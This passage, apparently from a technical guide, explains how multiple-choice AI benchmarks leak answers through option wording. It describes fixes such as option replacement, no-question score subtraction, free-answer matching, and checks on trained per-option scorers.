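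Cao and colleagues use a looser filter, which removes a question if any model under test picks the right option in at least two of four shuffles. A model that guesses meets that condition 26% of the time. If 17 models guessed independently, fewer than 1% of questions without a shortcut would survive. Real models make similar choices, so more survive in practice, but the filter must still remove many questions that have no shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, instead takes a majority vote of three strong models, because one model's results are noisy. The vote reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but a stronger model released later may still find shortcuts that the three missed.

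Replacing the wrong options can overcorrect. The legal study replaced them with correct answers to other questions, matched by subject, type and length, and Sonnet's accuracy without seeing the questions fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. A score that far below the 25% expected from guessing also indicates a shortcut, because a model could learn to avoid the option Sonnet tends to pick. When Sonnet wrote the new wrong options, it scored 38.1% without the questions, compared with 27.4% on the original options, but with only 113 questions the difference could be due to chance.

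One format without this leak comes from LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams. It has four-option questions that list numbered statements and then offer options such as "i and iii". Without the questions, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The format also suits per-option scoring, because "i and iii" refers to statements in the question, which the scorer is given, and not to other options, as "both A and C" does.

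### Subtracting the score without the question

Another remedy corrects the scores rather than the dataset. In *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, Cho, So and Lee (2025) score every option twice, once with the question and once without. The score without the question measures the influence of the options themselves, and the difference between the two scores measures the effect of the question. They then compare the model's two highest-scoring options. If the options contribute more to the winner's lead than the question does, they count the answer as "choice sensitive".

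Suppose a model gives these log-probabilities for the gas question:

| Option | Without the question | With the question | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | −2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| carbon dioxide | −5 | −2 | 3 |

Oxygen wins with a score of −1.5. The option texts favour oxygen by 3, while the question favours carbon dioxide by only 2.5, so the answer is choice sensitive.

Across several open models, about 20% to 40% of answers were choice sensitive when the prompt listed the options, compared with about 50% to 60% under cloze scoring. Cloze scoring, which hides the rival options, therefore made these models depend more on each option's wording. None of the models had a trained per-option head, which could learn to rely on wording either less or more.

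The proposed correction divides the change by the size of the score without the question:

$$\mathrm{NPSQ} = \frac{\ln P(o \mid q) - \ln P(o)}{-\ln P(o)}$$

For lettered lists, both probabilities also depend on the list. Oxygen gets 0.5/2 = 0.25 and carbon dioxide gets 3/5 = 0.6, so the corrected answer is carbon dioxide. Without a question, every option gets zero. Holtzman and colleagues applied a similar subtraction to GPT-3, without the division.

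To test the method, Cho and colleagues replaced one wrong option with an irrelevant but very common phrase. In an example from their slides, a man takes a loaf of bread out of the oven, and one option is "Hello, everyone." Under ordinary cloze scoring, Llama 3.1 8B chose the inserted phrase for 93% of HellaSwag questions. With the correction, it did so for fewer than 0.2%.

Like Holtzman and colleagues' correction, this one can discard useful evidence, because it doesn't distinguish a model's preference for a common text from its preference for a true one. On MMLU, Llama's preferences among the option texts led it to wrong answers more often than right ones under cloze scoring, so the correction raised accuracy. With lettered lists, they led it to right answers more often, and the correction slightly lowered accuracy.

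The raw scores of a trained scorer are not log-probabilities, so the division has no clear meaning, although a developer can still subtract the score an option gets without the question. But if most of the training reward came from the option texts alone, the scorer may have learned little about matching options to questions, and subtracting scores afterwards cannot fix that.

### Asking for a free answer

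Removing the options removes every cue they contain. In answer matching, the model gets only the question and writes an answer. A second model reads the question, the reference answer and the first model's answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. For the gas question, it would accept "CO2" as a match for "carbon dioxide".

Chandak and colleagues compared this with other ways of marking Qwen2.5-7B on difficult maths questions, where a program could check the written answers. They measured agreement with Scott's $\pi$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

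| Marking method | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |
| Judging each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Choosing from the full list | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

Judging each option separately reflected the model's written answers better than choosing from a list did, but still poorly. The model had to accept the right option and reject all the others to count as correct. That is stricter than picking the highest-scoring option, so the 0.43 doesn't carry over directly to a per-option scorer.

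On two science and general-knowledge benchmarks, recent models matched answers about as consistently as two human graders did. The total cost was no higher than for multiple choice, because models wrote shorter replies when they had no options to discuss.

Recent models still score much higher on multiple-choice questions than on free-answer ones. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that multiple-choice accuracy on news questions exceeded free-answer accuracy by an average of 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for GPT-4o mini. Not all of that gap comes from shortcuts, because the options also show how specific an answer should be and rule out most mistakes.

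Many questions have no single correct answer without their options. "Which of the following is correct?" has none, and other questions have several. After removing such cases, Chandak and colleagues kept 126 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. They also left open whether a model could fool the matcher. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) tried long, vague and multiple answers, and none raised scores. The choice of matcher did affect scores, as one two-billion-parameter model gave much higher marks than the others.

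Answer matching can't test a per-option scorer, because the scorer produces a number rather than a written answer. Developers can still use it to measure what the underlying language model knows, or to replace rewards based on answer letters in reinforcement learning. To find out whether the scorer uses the question, they have to change the scorer's inputs.

### Checking a trained scorer

The first check is to leave the question blank and measure accuracy on held-out data. A scorer that has never seen an empty question may behave oddly, so it is safer to also pair the options with unrelated questions, the control Mantha ran on the medical model. Any accuracy above chance then comes from the option texts.

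A developer can also train a second scorer from scratch on the option texts alone. Its accuracy shows how well the correct option can be predicted without the question, while the blanked test shows how much the original scorer relies on the option texts. If the second scorer reaches 45% and the original falls to 25% on the blanked test, the dataset has a shortcut that the original doesn't rely on.

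The next test is to keep each correct option and replace the wrong ones with wrong options from other questions in the same subject. With strictly separate scoring, the correct option's score can't change, so any change in accuracy comes from the new wrong options. If accuracy with the question blanked stays above chance, correct options in general look different from wrong ones. If it falls to chance, the cue was probably a contrast within each original list, such as a correct option slightly longer than the wrong ones listed with it. With the question restored, accuracy should be high, because most of the new options are off the topic.

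A stricter version uses correct answers to other questions as the wrong options. If a program draws them at random, all four options are random correct answers, so a per-option scorer that ignores the question has an expected accuracy of exactly 25%, however much it has learned about how correct answers look. Accuracy fell below 25% in the legal study's version, but there the model saw all the options together and the replacements were chosen for their similarity, neither of which applies here. A high score shows that the scorer uses the question, but it may do so only to recognise the topic, so measuring accuracy still requires the original wrong options.

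These checks need many questions. With 400 four-option questions, chance alone can move a guesser's score by about 4 percentage points in either direction. In the legal study, nine models looked no better than guessing on 400 questions, and measuring their small differences from guessing required the much larger set.

The last check is to test the model on a dataset built differently, preferably one whose wrong options come from other writers or another method. A held-out part of the same dataset has the same wording patterns, so a shortcut works as well there as in training. Stekel found that development tests drawn from the same pool as the training data overestimated every Crivo model's score on a leaderboard's private tests.

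The new dataset must also be free of training text. Stekel counted a task as unseen only if its source was not in the training data and fewer than 0.5% of its items overlapped with a training text. An item overlapped if it had an exact match of at least five words, or if at least 80% of its eight-word sequences appeared in one training text. This rule catches copied questions, but the right answer may tend to be the longest option in both datasets even when they share no text, so a developer should run the blanked-question check on the new dataset too.
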